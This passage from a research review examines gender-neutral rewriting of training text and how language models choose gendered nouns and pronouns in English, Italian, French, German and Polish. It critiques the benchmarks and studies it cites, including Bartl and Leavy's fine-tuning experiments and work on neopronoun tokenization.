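| Amrhein and colleagues | German, newspapers | 20.56 | 15.01 | 13.18 |
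| Doyen and Todirascu | French, Wikipedia | 12.61 | 4.03 | 6.57 |

Making Italian text gender-neutral often requires changing the whole sentence. Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, give the example "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" (all the senators have been informed), in which almost every word is masculine. A neutral version is "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione" (every member of the Senate has received the information). They measure neutrality and meaning separately, because a rewrite that left out the senators would be neutral but would lose part of the meaning. After fine-tuning on pairs of gendered and neutral sentences, relatively small models matched or beat the best of the larger open models. Small models do worse without this training, and *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025)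 reports that one trained from scratch on Italian mostly left the masculine forms in place.

### Training word embeddings on neutral text

Bartl and Leavy trained word embeddings from scratch to test whether neutral text reduces stereotypes. Fine-tuning an existing language model would have mixed the effect of the new text with what the model had already learned, and they lacked the resources to train a large one. Using about 250 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia, they trained one set of embeddings on the original text and another on a version rewritten by the rule-based NeuTral Rewriter. They made a third set by applying hard debiasing to the first.

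The table shows their results on WEAT, the word association test. The raw score is the difference between the scores of two sets of words, and the effect size also accounts for how much the scores vary from word to word. The last two rows are unrelated to gender.

| Comparison | Raw score, original text | Raw score, neutral text | Effect size, original text | Effect size, neutral text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
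| Men's and women's names with careers and family | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Mathematics and arts with gendered words | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.37 | 1.51 |
| Science and arts with gendered words | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Stereotyped professions with gendered words | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
| Computer science and childcare with gendered words | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1.87 | 1.18 |
| Flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 1.44 |
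| Instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words | 2.97 | 2.81 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

All five raw scores for gender fell, and Bartl and Leavy conclude that neutral text reduces stereotyping. The effect sizes support this conclusion less strongly. Halving every name's score would halve the raw difference but leave the effect size unchanged, because the names would be just as clearly separated. That is roughly what happened with careers and family, where the raw score fell by 17% and the effect size hardly moved. The effect sizes rose for mathematics and science. Only the comparison of computer science and childcare improved substantially on both measures.

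The last two rows suggest that some of the reduction was unrelated to gender. The scores for flowers and instruments fell by 5–7%, although the rewriting should not have affected them, and the score for science fell by only 5%. The scores for careers and professions fell more, so neutral text probably did weaken those associations somewhat.

Hard debiasing reduced the raw scores far more, but it made the words' original gender associations easier to recover by clustering. Training on neutral text avoided that side effect but removed very little of the hidden bias. Clustering accuracy fell only from 66% to 64%, and a classifier could identify a word's gender association 96% of the time, down from 98%. Because Bartl and Leavy trained only one set of embeddings on each text, differences of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

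The rewriting also removed "he" and "she" from the text, so the new embeddings had no entries for them. Bartl and Leavy accepted this because they thought their measurements didn't depend on those pronouns. Their absence doesn't affect the comparison of names with careers. But the standard WEAT word lists for mathematics and science include "he" and "she", so if the experiment used those lists, it compared slightly different words before and after the rewriting. On two general tests of word meaning, the neutral embeddings scored at most 0.01 lower than the originals, so the rewriting did little damage to ordinary vocabulary.

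### Fine-tuning language models on neutral text

In an earlier study, Bartl and Leavy fine-tuned existing language models. They built their catalogue of 692 word pairs by searching 200 million tokens of web text for gendered nouns. They discarded false matches such as "german", "ramen" and misspellings of "cameraman", which left 663 candidates. After checking these against an online dictionary and by hand, they kept about 350 singular nouns and added their plurals. Words with feminine beginnings or endings made up only about a fifth of the catalogue. "Spokesman" appeared 44,004 times in the sample and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times.

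Choosing replacements took some judgement. "Chairman" becomes "chairperson", but "fireman" can't become "fireperson", so the catalogue uses "fire fighter". A "crewman" becomes a "crew member", a "hitman" an "assassin", a "huntsman" a "hunter" and a "man-crush" a "crush". The catalogue gives one replacement for each word, so the rewritten text is more uniform than real usage. A model would be trained on text that uses "chairperson" throughout, although many writers prefer "chair".

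The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, RoBERTa and PHI-1.5 on about 514,000 tokens. This is tiny compared with the models' pretraining data, but they cite research suggesting that biases in fine-tuning text influence a model's behaviour more than biases in pretraining text. In one version of the text, they replaced only the nouns. In the other, they also used the NeuTral Rewriter to rewrite the pronouns. They trained each model on its text for either one or three passes.

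They measured the results with three tests:

- CrowS-Pairs uses 262 pairs of sentences about gender, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men know how to drive". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype, so 50 is ideal.
- RedditBias uses sentences from the online forum Reddit, such as "his mom is seriously devoted to cleaning", and versions that name another group, in this case "dad". It compares how well the model predicts the two versions. Zero means no overall difference, and negative scores indicate bias against women or, in a separate set of sentences, queer people.
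- HONEST asks the model to complete sentences such as "the sister should work as a", then counts completions that contain words from a list of hurtful terms. The ideal score is 0%.

The table gives the results before fine-tuning and after three passes through the text.

| Model | Fine-tuning text | CrowS-Pairs | RedditBias (women) | HONEST (women and men, %) | HONEST (queer people, %) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
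| GPT-2 | None | 56.87 | −1.28 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-2 | Neutral nouns | 54.58 | −1.54 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-2 | Neutral nouns and pronouns | 54.20 | −1.54 | 12.4 | 12.6 |
| PHI-1.5 | None | 55.73 | −1.83 | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| PHI-1.5 | Neutral nouns | 51.91 | −2.72 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| PHI-1.5 | Neutral nouns and pronouns | 51.91 | −2.71 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| RoBERTa | None | 60.15 | −0.50 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| RoBERTa | Neutral nouns | 52.87 | −1.61 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
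| RoBERTa | Neutral nouns and pronouns | 49.04 | 0.22 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

RoBERTa had the best results. After training on text with neutral nouns and pronouns, its CrowS-Pairs score fell by 11 points to almost exactly the ideal, and it improved on the other tests too. PHI-1.5, the newest of the three models, also improved on CrowS-Pairs but became more biased on RedditBias and produced slightly more hurtful completions about women and men. GPT-2's gains were small. Its CrowS-Pairs score fell from 56.87 to 54.20, a difference of seven sentence pairs.

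Thakur and colleagues (2023) had earlier fine-tuned models on small sets of examples with gendered words replaced by neutral ones or by phrases naming both genders. According to Bartl and Leavy, their largest reduction on CrowS-Pairs was about 2.7 points, for a smaller version of RoBERTa. The larger fall in the later study doesn't prove that its catalogue is better, because the models and fine-tuning texts differed.

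### What the scores can establish

The main weakness of the fine-tuning study is that it does not control for the effect of extra training. Bartl and Leavy compared models trained on neutral text with models that had received no extra training, but they did not train a model on the same sentences in their original wording. All the fine-tuned models therefore saw extra web pages, news and Wikipedia, and the last two are mostly edited prose that contains few insults. This extra text could reduce hurtful completions whether or not "fireman" had been changed to "fire fighter". Bartl and Leavy already had the original sentences, so adding the control would take only a few more training runs.

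The scores are also noisy. With 262 pairs, a model that chose at random would usually score between about 44 and 56 on CrowS-Pairs. PHI-1.5 was within that range before any fine-tuning, so the test had little bias to detect. RoBERTa started clearly outside that range, but its RedditBias score went from −0.50 to −2.62 after one pass through the text with neutral nouns and pronouns, then to 0.22 after three. An effect that varies this much with the length of training may vary just as much with the random starting point, and repeated runs would be needed to rule this out.

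An overall score can also hide opposite changes. CrowS-Pairs combines sentences that express a stereotype with sentences that contradict one. GPT-2's overall score improved after three training passes over text with neutral nouns and pronouns, but on the sentences that express a stereotype, the model favoured the stereotype more often (56.6% of the time, up from 53.5%).

Bartl and Leavy acknowledge that bias tests often disagree and that other researchers have found faults in CrowS-Pairs. The driving example has one such fault, since its two sentences differ in "don't" as well as in gender, and a model might favour one because of the negation. *Taking a step back Measuring and mitigating bias in language models*, a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, argues more generally that bias tests have multiplied without much clarity about what their scores measure.

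HONEST also has a problem with newer models. When *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* applied it to recent chat models, all of them avoided completing the sentences naturally, and one often produced tables or unrelated text. A model that doesn't answer scores well because it writes no hurtful words, but this doesn't show that it treats women and men alike.

The study also did not measure how fine-tuning affected the models' general ability. The replacements ignored context, so some training sentences were probably ungrammatical or nonsensical. Half a million tokens may be too few to do much harm, but a developer would want to check before using the method on a larger scale. *Gender-Inclusive Language in Bias Measurement and Mitigation for Large Language Models*, Bartl's 2025 doctoral thesis, calls neutral training text "a promising approach" to reducing stereotypes.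 These results justify that description if it means that the approach deserves a better test.

### Changing a larger model from the inside

The largest models in Bartl and Leavy's study had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Research on larger models has mostly tested whether they can produce neutral wording on request. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* worked with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which have seven to eight billion parameters. The researchers looked for neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or neutral sentences. One of their measures is

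d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2),

where μ₁ is a neuron's average activity on sentences of one type, μ₂ is its average on the other two types, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the corresponding variances. A neuron with a high d for neutral sentences is much more active on "they" and "firefighter" than on gendered words. Most of the neurons they found on the larger of their two datasets were in the first three layers of the model.

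They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in a masculine, feminine or neutral form while switching off the neurons associated with the other two. Two people reviewed 200 of the results and judged that the output had the requested gender in about 86% of cases without the intervention and 94–99% with it. One thought the meaning was preserved slightly more often with the intervention, while the other thought it was preserved less often, in 86% of cases rather than 93%.

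Neutral wording was the hardest to control. When the researchers kept only the neutral neurons active, the share of neutral words rose in just one of four tests, by 0.22 percentage points. A rival method raised it by 5.81 points in the same test, but the researchers prefer their own because it has fewer unintended effects on masculine and feminine words. A developer who mainly wants neutral output might prefer the rival method.

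The instructions always stated which gender to use, so this experiment measures how well a model follows a request, not whether it would assume that an engineer is a man when the instructions don't mention gender. But controlling the wording as the model writes has an advantage over rewriting the training text, because a user could ask for "she" in one document and "they" in another.

### Neutralising particular people

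The two examples in Bartl and Leavy's papers show a flaw in how they apply the reform. In "He told newsmen", the rewriter changed "He" to "They", although the pronoun referred to a particular man. The other, from Wikipedia, is about a fireman called Zachary who avoids commitments because of his parents' troubled relationship. In the rewritten version, Zachary is a firefighter, "their parents' relationship" was marked by conflict, and "they are opposed to commitments". Changing "fireman" is ordinary neutralisation, but changing "he" is not, because it referred to Zachary rather than to people in general. The new sentence is also less clear, since "they" could refer to the parents.

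This flaw affects the person described: if Zachary goes by "he", the rewriter has degendered him, and it would do the same to a trans woman who goes by "she". Sun and colleagues say they want to help people use technology with their chosen pronouns, and that no system should guess those pronouns. A program that turns every "he" and "she" into "they" doesn't guess, but it overrides the pronouns people have already chosen.

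Whether a program rewrites only generic pronouns or all gendered pronouns also affects how to interpret the training experiments. Suppose a text contains 100 sentences about firefighters, of which 80 are about particular men, 5 are about particular women and 15 are rules that use generic "he". Originally, 95 sentences have "he" and 5 have "she". If the program rewrites only the generic sentences, 80 still have "he", 5 have "she" and 15 have "they". If it rewrites everything, all 100 have "they".

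The second version would probably weaken the link between firefighters and men much more than the first, but mostly by deleting true information about who the firefighters were rather than by correcting a misleading use of "he". A developer may have good reasons to reduce the imbalance, and could do so without removing anyone's pronoun by adding text about women who fight fires. Bartl and Leavy rewrote generic and specific pronouns together, so we can't separate the two effects in their results.

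The usual test scores don't reveal the problem. In the English test sets, the correct rewrite of every "he" is "they", so a rewriter would score lower for leaving Zachary's pronoun alone. Piergentili and colleagues tested their Italian systems only on sentences whose gender marking was unnecessary, which shows whether a system removes unnecessary marking but not whether it keeps marking that should stay.

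Amrhein and colleagues deliberately included sentences about particular people in their German tests. They point out that the original pronouns may be wrong. For instance, when a Turkish sentence doesn't show a person's gender, a system translating it into English may choose the wrong pronoun. This is a good reason to rewrite machine translations from such languages, but a much weaker reason to rewrite a news report by a journalist who has met the person.

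Making the language about a person gender-neutral does no harm if the person is invented and the purpose is measurement. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) rewrites "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair" with "they". The Italian translation often has to give the developer a gender, so removing the English clue shows which gender a translation system uses by default.

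For training text, Bartl and Leavy suggest that future studies rewrite only generic pronouns, or only a proportion of all pronouns. Rewriting only generic pronouns fits the reformers' aim, but rewriting a proportion of all pronouns would still degender people, though less often. Their results also suggest the simpler option of replacing nouns and leaving pronouns alone. After one pass of fine-tuning on text with only the nouns neutralized, RoBERTa scored 50.19 on CrowS-Pairs, slightly closer to the ideal than when pronouns were neutralized too. All three models also got their best HONEST scores after fine-tuning with neutral nouns only, except that no fine-tuning helped PHI-1.5 on sentences about women and men. Replacing only nouns would leave generic "he" in place, and it would still change "businesswoman" for someone who has chosen the word.

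Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, trained models to distinguish masculine nouns that stand for people in general from those that refer to men, a distinction the English rewriters do not make. Two annotators rewrote Polish texts by hand and a third checked the results. They replaced the generic nouns, mostly with pairs of masculine and feminine forms, and kept the nouns that referred to men. They also left words such as "wujek" (uncle) and the neutral "rodzic" (parent) unchanged. The two annotators usually agreed about which words needed changing, so people can apply the distinction fairly consistently.

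The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on about 23,500 of these examples. Before training, the best of them, Bielik-11B, made less than 1% of the required changes, or about 15% with detailed instructions in English. After training, it made about 65% of the changes without those instructions, and about 73% of the words it introduced matched a human version. The remaining 27% include every kind of mistake, so the score doesn't measure how often the model gave a feminine form to a group of men. The experiment tested only whether the models could rewrite and translate text, not whether the training weakened their stereotypes.

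*Towards AI-Assisted Inclusive Language Writing in Italian Formal Communications* (La Quatra, 2025) describes a writing tool that finds non-inclusive passages, explains what it found and suggests alternatives. A writer who knows Zachary can reject the suggestion. No one could review 250 million tokens of training text this way, so a developer would have to rely on a program like Bielik-11B and check a sample of its changes by hand.

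## Tests of the gendered nouns that language models choose

Developers need to know which words a model already chooses before they change it. Several studies have given unaltered models a sentence to complete, a text to revise or a question to answer, and recorded the nouns and pronouns they produced. In English, models tend to choose neutral nouns when the request draws attention to gender. In French and German, they mostly use masculine nouns unless told not to.

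### What models treat as correct English

*Do language models practice what they preach?* tests nine models: three older OpenAI models, three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three Llama models from Meta. The researchers used 52 sets of role nouns, such as "congressperson", "congresswoman" and "congressman", and 40 sentences with a gap for a pronoun. They combined each with 40 names and calculated the relative probability of the reform word,

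p(reform | i) = p(v_r | i) / Σ p(v | i),

where i is the prompt, v_r is the neutral word and the sum runs over all the words v in the set. Suppose a model continues "Casey is a" with "congressperson" with a probability of 0.002, "congresswoman" with 0.003 and "congressman" with 0.005. The relative probability of the reform word is 0.002 / 0.010, or 20%.

The formula compares the three words only with one another, so a model's score doesn't rise if it is more likely to write "member of Congress". Some of the neutral words are also rarely used, such as "gentleperson", "wingperson" and "cow herder" (for "cowboy"), so a low score doesn't always mean that a model avoids gender-neutral language.

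To find out what the models associate with good English, the researchers began some prompts by asking for "correct" language, "natural" language or language with one of five other good qualities. Other prompts asked the model to sound progressive or conservative. The researchers then checked which of these two political instructions gave results closer to those for "correct" and similar words. For example, if a model used "they" 5% of the time when asked for correct language, 4% when asked to sound conservative and 20% when asked to sound progressive, the researchers would count the model's "correct" language as conservative.

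The results for role nouns varied from model to model, but in the use of singular "they", "correct" language was closer to conservative than to progressive language. The result for "they" covers seven models, because two Flan-T5 models didn't use it more when asked to sound progressive and so couldn't be tested. The researchers suggest that neutral role nouns are now standard enough to seem correct whatever the writer's politics, while singular "they" is not.

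They also tried instructions that described political values without naming a group. Some asked for "inclusive" language or told the model to avoid misgendering anyone, while others asked for traditional values or told it to avoid "overly PC language". With these instructions, "correct" language was closer to the conservative side in almost all cases, even for role nouns. The main reason was that asking for "inclusive" language, which comes close to naming the reform, produced more reform words than asking the model to sound progressive.

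The result for "they" also needs caution, because half of the names were strongly gendered, such as John and Emma. Many people who accept singular "they" would still write "John left his computer on", so a model's use of "his" there isn't necessarily a rejection of non-binary people. But an instruction to write "correct" English is not politically neutral if it makes a model avoid "they" even for a gender-neutral name like Casey.

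These preferences are language ideologies in the sense that they link correctness with one group's way of writing. A model can show them without having beliefs, because its training text contains people's judgements about language. Bartl and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which BERT, an older model, chose role nouns most like those chosen by people with moderate to conservative views.

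The researchers also found that models used more reform words when the prompt drew attention to word choice. Their regression coefficients, read as log-odds, imply that Llama 3.1's share of neutral role nouns was about 28% in a plain sentence and 45% when the prompt first listed the three options. The share for "they" rose from about 4% in a plain sentence to 80% after a note that the person used they/them pronouns. The GPT and Llama models mostly followed this pattern, but the Flan-T5 models were erratic, and the larger ones were no more consistent. A user who asks a model about inclusive language may therefore overestimate how often it uses reform words in ordinary writing.

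### Revising a friend's web page

Watson and colleagues asked language models to revise a sentence for a friend's "About Me" page. They took 527 sentences from real personal websites and wrote three versions of each, with a masculine, a feminine and a neutral role noun. They paired each version with nine introductions describing the friend. Some only used a pronoun ("My friend is writing her 'About Me' page"), while others stated the friend's pronouns or gender. This gave 14,229 prompts, which they gave to GPT-4o and smaller models from Meta, Google and Mistral.

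All four models usually replaced gendered nouns with neutral nouns or other neutral phrases, such as "outdoor enthusiast" for "outdoorsman". They did so far more consistently when the friend was non-binary or used "they". When the friend was a woman or a man, they often kept a noun that matched the friend's gender. In the study's regression, the odds that GPT-4o would revise a masculine noun were about 23 times as high for a friend who was non-binary or used "they" as for a friend who was a man or used "he". For the other models, the odds were roughly three to seven times as high.

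The models' choices are closer to trans-inclusive reform than to feminist neutralisation, and the models would probably still call Dana, the trans woman who runs a software firm, a "businesswoman". But no prompt specified which noun the friend preferred, so the models inferred it from gender or pronouns. Their choices also risk repeating the pattern that Ehrlich and King found in the 1990s, when "chairperson" came to suggest a woman. If models write "chairperson" mainly for non-binary people, readers may start to assume that a "chairperson" is non-binary.

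Declaring the friend's pronouns made the models more likely to make a revision, even when the declaration added no information. It multiplied GPT-4o's odds of making a revision by about 11, and the other models' odds by about 2.6. In one example, a model kept "fireman" when the introduction only used the friend's pronoun, but changed it to "firefighter" when the introduction declared the same pronouns.

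The models also revised feminine nouns more often when a sentence's subject matter suggested a man, but they didn't revise masculine nouns more often when it suggested a woman. The models usually avoid the masculine generic, but Watson and colleagues think the models may still treat masculine nouns as more widely applicable, because their training text includes writing from the years when those nouns were the default.

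Models often explained their revisions, and the explanations varied with the friend's gender. For prompts that stated the friend's gender, the table shows how often explanations for replacing a gendered noun with a neutral one used words associated with each reason.

| Friend | Inclusive | Modern | Professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-binary person | 58% | 6% | 4% |
| Woman | 48% | 18% | 20% |
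| Man | 38% | 17% | 17% |

The models' explanations also supported opposite views of reform. When models replaced a gendered noun, 29% of their explanations mentioned inclusiveness, compared with 6% when they replaced a neutral noun. Explanations for replacing neutral nouns more often described the old word as unnatural or non-standard. One user might be told that "outdoorsman" isn't inclusive, and another that "outdoorsperson" doesn't sound natural. These explanations can influence readers even if they don't reveal why a model chose a word.

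### French answers to general questions

Revision prompts already contain a role noun. Doyen and Todirascu instead asked six models questions in French, most of which had nothing to do with gender, such as whether goldfish can survive in mint syrup, and looked for masculine generics in the answers. They published the results in October 2026, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3.

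To find the generics, they built a database of 16,652 French nouns for people. They removed prompts and answers that seemed to be about particular men, for example because they contained a name. They also had GPT-4o mini check whether each noun referred to a person, since a word like "facteur" can mean either "postman" or "factor". In a sample of 500 texts, its decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

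When the prompt contained no masculine generic, 27.57% of the models' answers contained one. The table compares the models' answers with two sets of human answers, one from French Wikipedia users and one from OpenAssistant, a project that collected conversations for training chatbots.

| Writer | All answers with a masculine generic | Answers mentioning people with a masculine generic | Masculine generics as a share of nouns for people |
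| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia users | 30.9% | 72.8% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 73.6% | 58.9% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 27.7% | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.6% | 75.6% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.8% | 72.1% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.7% | 69.1% | 55.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 26.6% | 75.8% | 56.7% |
| OpenAssistant contributors | 22.9% | 73.9% | 64.8% |

The figure of 27.57% is low mainly because most answers, such as one about goldfish, mention no people. Among answers that do, the rate is 69–76% for both models and people. The OpenAssistant contributors have the lowest rate in the first column because only about 31% of their answers mention people, compared with 42% for the Wikipedia users. When they did mention people, they used masculine generics about as often as the others. By the last measure, both groups of people used masculine generics more than any model did.

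These models therefore seem to have reproduced ordinary French usage without making it more masculine. The comparison is rough, because people and models were mostly answering different questions. Of the 10,000 prompts for the models, only 677 came from the two human-written collections. The rest were translations of English prompts or questions that GPT-3.5 had written. The count of "generics" also includes 409 uses of "homme" (man), which is among the fifteen most common, and some of those uses probably referred to men.

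When the prompt contained a masculine generic, 78.55% of the answers did too. Doyen and Todirascu conclude that people who use masculine generics get more of them in the answers. But these prompts also differed in topic. An answer to a question about how to become a "sauveteur" (lifeguard) almost has to mention lifeguards, so much of the rise from 27.57% comes from the topic. Among answers that mention people, the rate rose less, from 69–76% to 92–96%. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to ask the same question with "sauveteur" and with a paired or neutral form.

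Fewer than 1% of answers to the first set of prompts contained an inclusive form such as "il ou elle" (he or she) or a contracted pair. Llama 3 used these forms most often, but it sometimes put feminine endings on words that don't refer to people. Neutral nouns appeared in about 9–13% of answers, most often "personne" (person). No model used a neopronoun except to explain what one was.

### Inclusive nouns and system prompts in German

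French models rarely choose inclusive nouns, but a user can supply them. Bartl and colleagues tested whether doing so affects what a model writes next, using sentence pairs like those Gygax's team had given to students. The first sentence mentioned a group, such as athletes, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to "men", "women" and "people" in the second.

In English, they looked most closely at Qwen 2.5, the largest of their six models, with 32 billion parameters. It generally matched the gender of the first noun, so "people" was the most probable word after "athletes". But "men" was three times as probable as "women" after neutral nouns, and more probable than "people" after feminine nouns such as "sportswomen". The bias was stronger in the singular, where "he" was almost nine times as probable as "they" after "the athlete". The other English models gave similar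 results, apart from a version of GPT-2 that Bartl and Leavy had fine-tuned on neutral text.

The German test used one model with seven billion parameters and ten nouns in eight forms, including pairs, the capital I and the gender star. "Männer" (men) was the most probable word after every form, even the feminine "Tierärztinnen" (female vets). Bartl and colleagues conclude that the model's bias overrode all the inclusive forms they tested.

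This conclusion accurately describes the probabilities, but it may reveal little about how the model interpreted the nouns. A preference for "Männer" (men) after a noun that can only mean women suggests that the model generally favored that word in that position. The scoring may have added to this preference, because when a model split a word into pieces, the researchers counted only the probability of the first piece, which could also begin another word, such as "Mädchen" (girls).

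Comparing the forms with one another avoids most of this problem, because the same preference applies to all of them. Every inclusive form made "Frauen" (women) and "Personen" (persons) more probable than the masculine noun did, and the gender star raised the probability of "Frauen" the most. This is the best evidence so far that a model responds to inclusive nouns somewhat as human readers do, though the German evidence comes from a single small model.

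When the researchers had the German model generate its own continuations, the masculine bias was also much weaker. The model generally used inclusive or neutral nouns after inclusive ones, and tended to write another pair after a pair. This pilot had only 160 continuations, labelled by a single researcher, and the model often repeated the noun from the first sentence. Repetition is still useful to someone who wants inclusive output, because a prompt with "Tierärzt*innen" makes the same form likely in the answer.

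A newer German test, *GRUFF* (2026), measures whether models keep using the pronoun that a text has introduced for someone. It found only weak stereotyping and no difference between masculine and feminine pronouns, perhaps because German articles and nouns give a model several clues to a person's gender. Performance with neopronouns and gender-inclusive nouns was mixed. These results are compatible with the masculine bias that Bartl and colleagues found, since keeping to a stated gender is easier than choosing a word when no gender is given.

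Companies can also ask for inclusive wording in a system prompt, an instruction that applies to every conversation. Schmidt and Hess developed a way to test such instructions in German in *Tackling the Generic Masculine* (2026). They wrote 50 requests, each in a masculine, feminine and neutral version, and had a small Mistral model answer all 150. A larger Llama model classified each answer as masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed. Mixed answers use masculine and feminine pairs or forms such as "Lehrer*innen" (teachers). According to a summary by Doyen and Todirascu, a strict instruction to write neutrally produced substantially more neutral and mixed answers.

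A system prompt is much cheaper than rewriting training text, and a company can withdraw it if users object. But the prompt can degender people. Schmidt and Hess use one score for neutral or inclusive wording and another for whether the answer keeps the gender in the request. If a user asks about an actress and the answer uses "performer", the neutrality score rises and the gender-matching score falls, so a developer who looked only at neutrality would count the change as an improvement.

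### Neutral wording and missing women

Greater use of neutral words doesn't guarantee that women and men appear equally in the rest of the text. For *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story in which a talking animal says "I must go to the river" or names one of three other places. They varied the animal, the place and the randomness of the output, which gave 23,800 stories. They recorded the pronouns used for the animal and compared them with those in stories by 1,327 readers of The Pudding, an online magazine.

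The table adds a last column, calculated from their figures, for the share of feminine characters among those with a gender.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine among gendered characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
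| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Average of the models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Human respondents | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Almost no feminine characters appeared, and just over half of those that did were cats. The newer GPT-5.1 wrote about masculine animals far more often than GPT-4o did.

People had written only about the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories. In those, 65.6% of the animals were neutral, 31.6% masculine and 2.8% feminine. That is 19 percentage points more neutral characters than in the human stories, 8 points fewer masculine ones and almost 11 points fewer feminine ones. People had written about far fewer feminine characters than masculine ones to begin with, so the extra neutral characters seem to have replaced feminine ones disproportionately.

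Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers encourage neutral wording to counteract the models' known gender bias, but they argue that relying on it may make the bias worse. The differences between the models don't support a simple version of this argument. OLMo 3 used neutral wording the most but had the highest share of feminine characters among those with a gender, while GPT-5.1 used it the least and had one of the lowest shares. The study doesn't show that neutral wording causes the imbalance, although it clearly fails to correct it.

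The models' neutral wording also differed from the reformers' neutralisation. The models almost always wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name, and used "they" for a single animal in only one story. "It" is ordinary English for a pig but an insult when used for a person. The results still illustrate the feminist objection that neutral wording can hide women. Finkley and colleagues want models to distribute genders more evenly among invented characters, which is possible in fiction because no real person's pronouns are involved.

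### Newer models and everyday requests

No test of role nouns seems to cover the leading models of late 2026. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) includes models from earlier in the year, but it tests whether they attribute stereotyped phrases to men or women. Gemini 3.1 Pro attributed feminine phrases to men more readily than masculine phrases to women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse in one of the tests, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 showed no significant difference. Because results vary this much between companies, it is risky to predict a new model's choice of nouns from an old one's.

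*ProText* (2026), a test of how models refer to people in longer texts, gives examples of newer models choosing nouns without prompting. Asked to rewrite messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender, GPT and Gemini models used "individual", "customer" and "local resident". Gemini wrote that the customer was buying a present for "their husband", without inferring from the husband that the customer was a woman. These are selected examples of good behaviour, so they don't show how common it is.

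A test prompt can change what the model writes. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied how measurements of gender bias change when a test's purpose is more or less obvious, and they describe the biases as brittle. They compare the problem to psychology experiments in which participants respond to what the task seems to demand. Both studies of English role nouns also found that models used more neutral words when a prompt listed the options or declared someone's pronouns. Few people who want help with a web page do either, so tests that mention gender probably overestimate how inclusive everyday output is.

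Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria which gender they associated with 22 jobs and household roles, then tested eight models. When asked directly, the models gave answers close to those of the local respondents, but when they wrote media content in major local languages, they made the people in it male much more often. Outside the United States, this shift was much smaller and not statistically significant when the prompts were in English. A company that tested its model only in English could therefore miss the bias that users in those countries would see.

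## Tests of language models on non-binary people and their pronouns

Neopronouns such as "xe" are harder for language models than "he", "she" or "they", largely because training text contains so few of them. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) reports about 220 times as many masculine pronouns as forms of "xe" in C4, the web text used to train Google's T5 models. *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy, 2022) reports 24,697 uses of "themself" but only 24 of "xemself" in 127 million lines from Reddit.

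Rarity also affects how a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits a word. Tokenizers usually start with single characters and repeatedly join the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, so common words end up as one token while rare words stay in pieces. In an example from *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023), "him" is one token but "xem" becomes "x" and "em". Since "em" also occurs in many unrelated words, its embedding carries little information about pronouns. The tokenizer studied in the paper used an average of 1.20 tokens for each form of "he" and "she", and 1.87 for each form of a neopronoun.

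Some models don't treat "xe" as a pronoun. Ovalle and colleagues had Pythia, a family of open models, choose between correct sentences and faulty ones with a stray word such as "the" or "those" before the pronoun. The smallest model chose a faulty sentence in 85% of cases with "xe", compared with 24% for "he" and 17% for "she". A model twenty times larger did so in 93% of cases with "xe".

### From fixed lists to an open class

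Even a model that handled every existing neopronoun would soon be out of date. Lauscher and colleagues argue that English pronouns, which linguists traditionally treat as a closed class (a small set of words that rarely gains members), now behave more like an open class, as nouns do. Some people make a pronoun from a noun, as in "star" and "starself", or from an emoji. Others alternate between several sets, or want people to use only their name.

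Lauscher and colleagues therefore drew up five requirements for language software and checked them in a survey. The table gives their own assessment of four designs.

| Design | Doesn't guess from names | Accepts existing neopronouns | Accepts new ones | Allows several or changing sets | Lets people set their own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary statistical model | No | No | No | No | No |
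| A category for "other" pronouns | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
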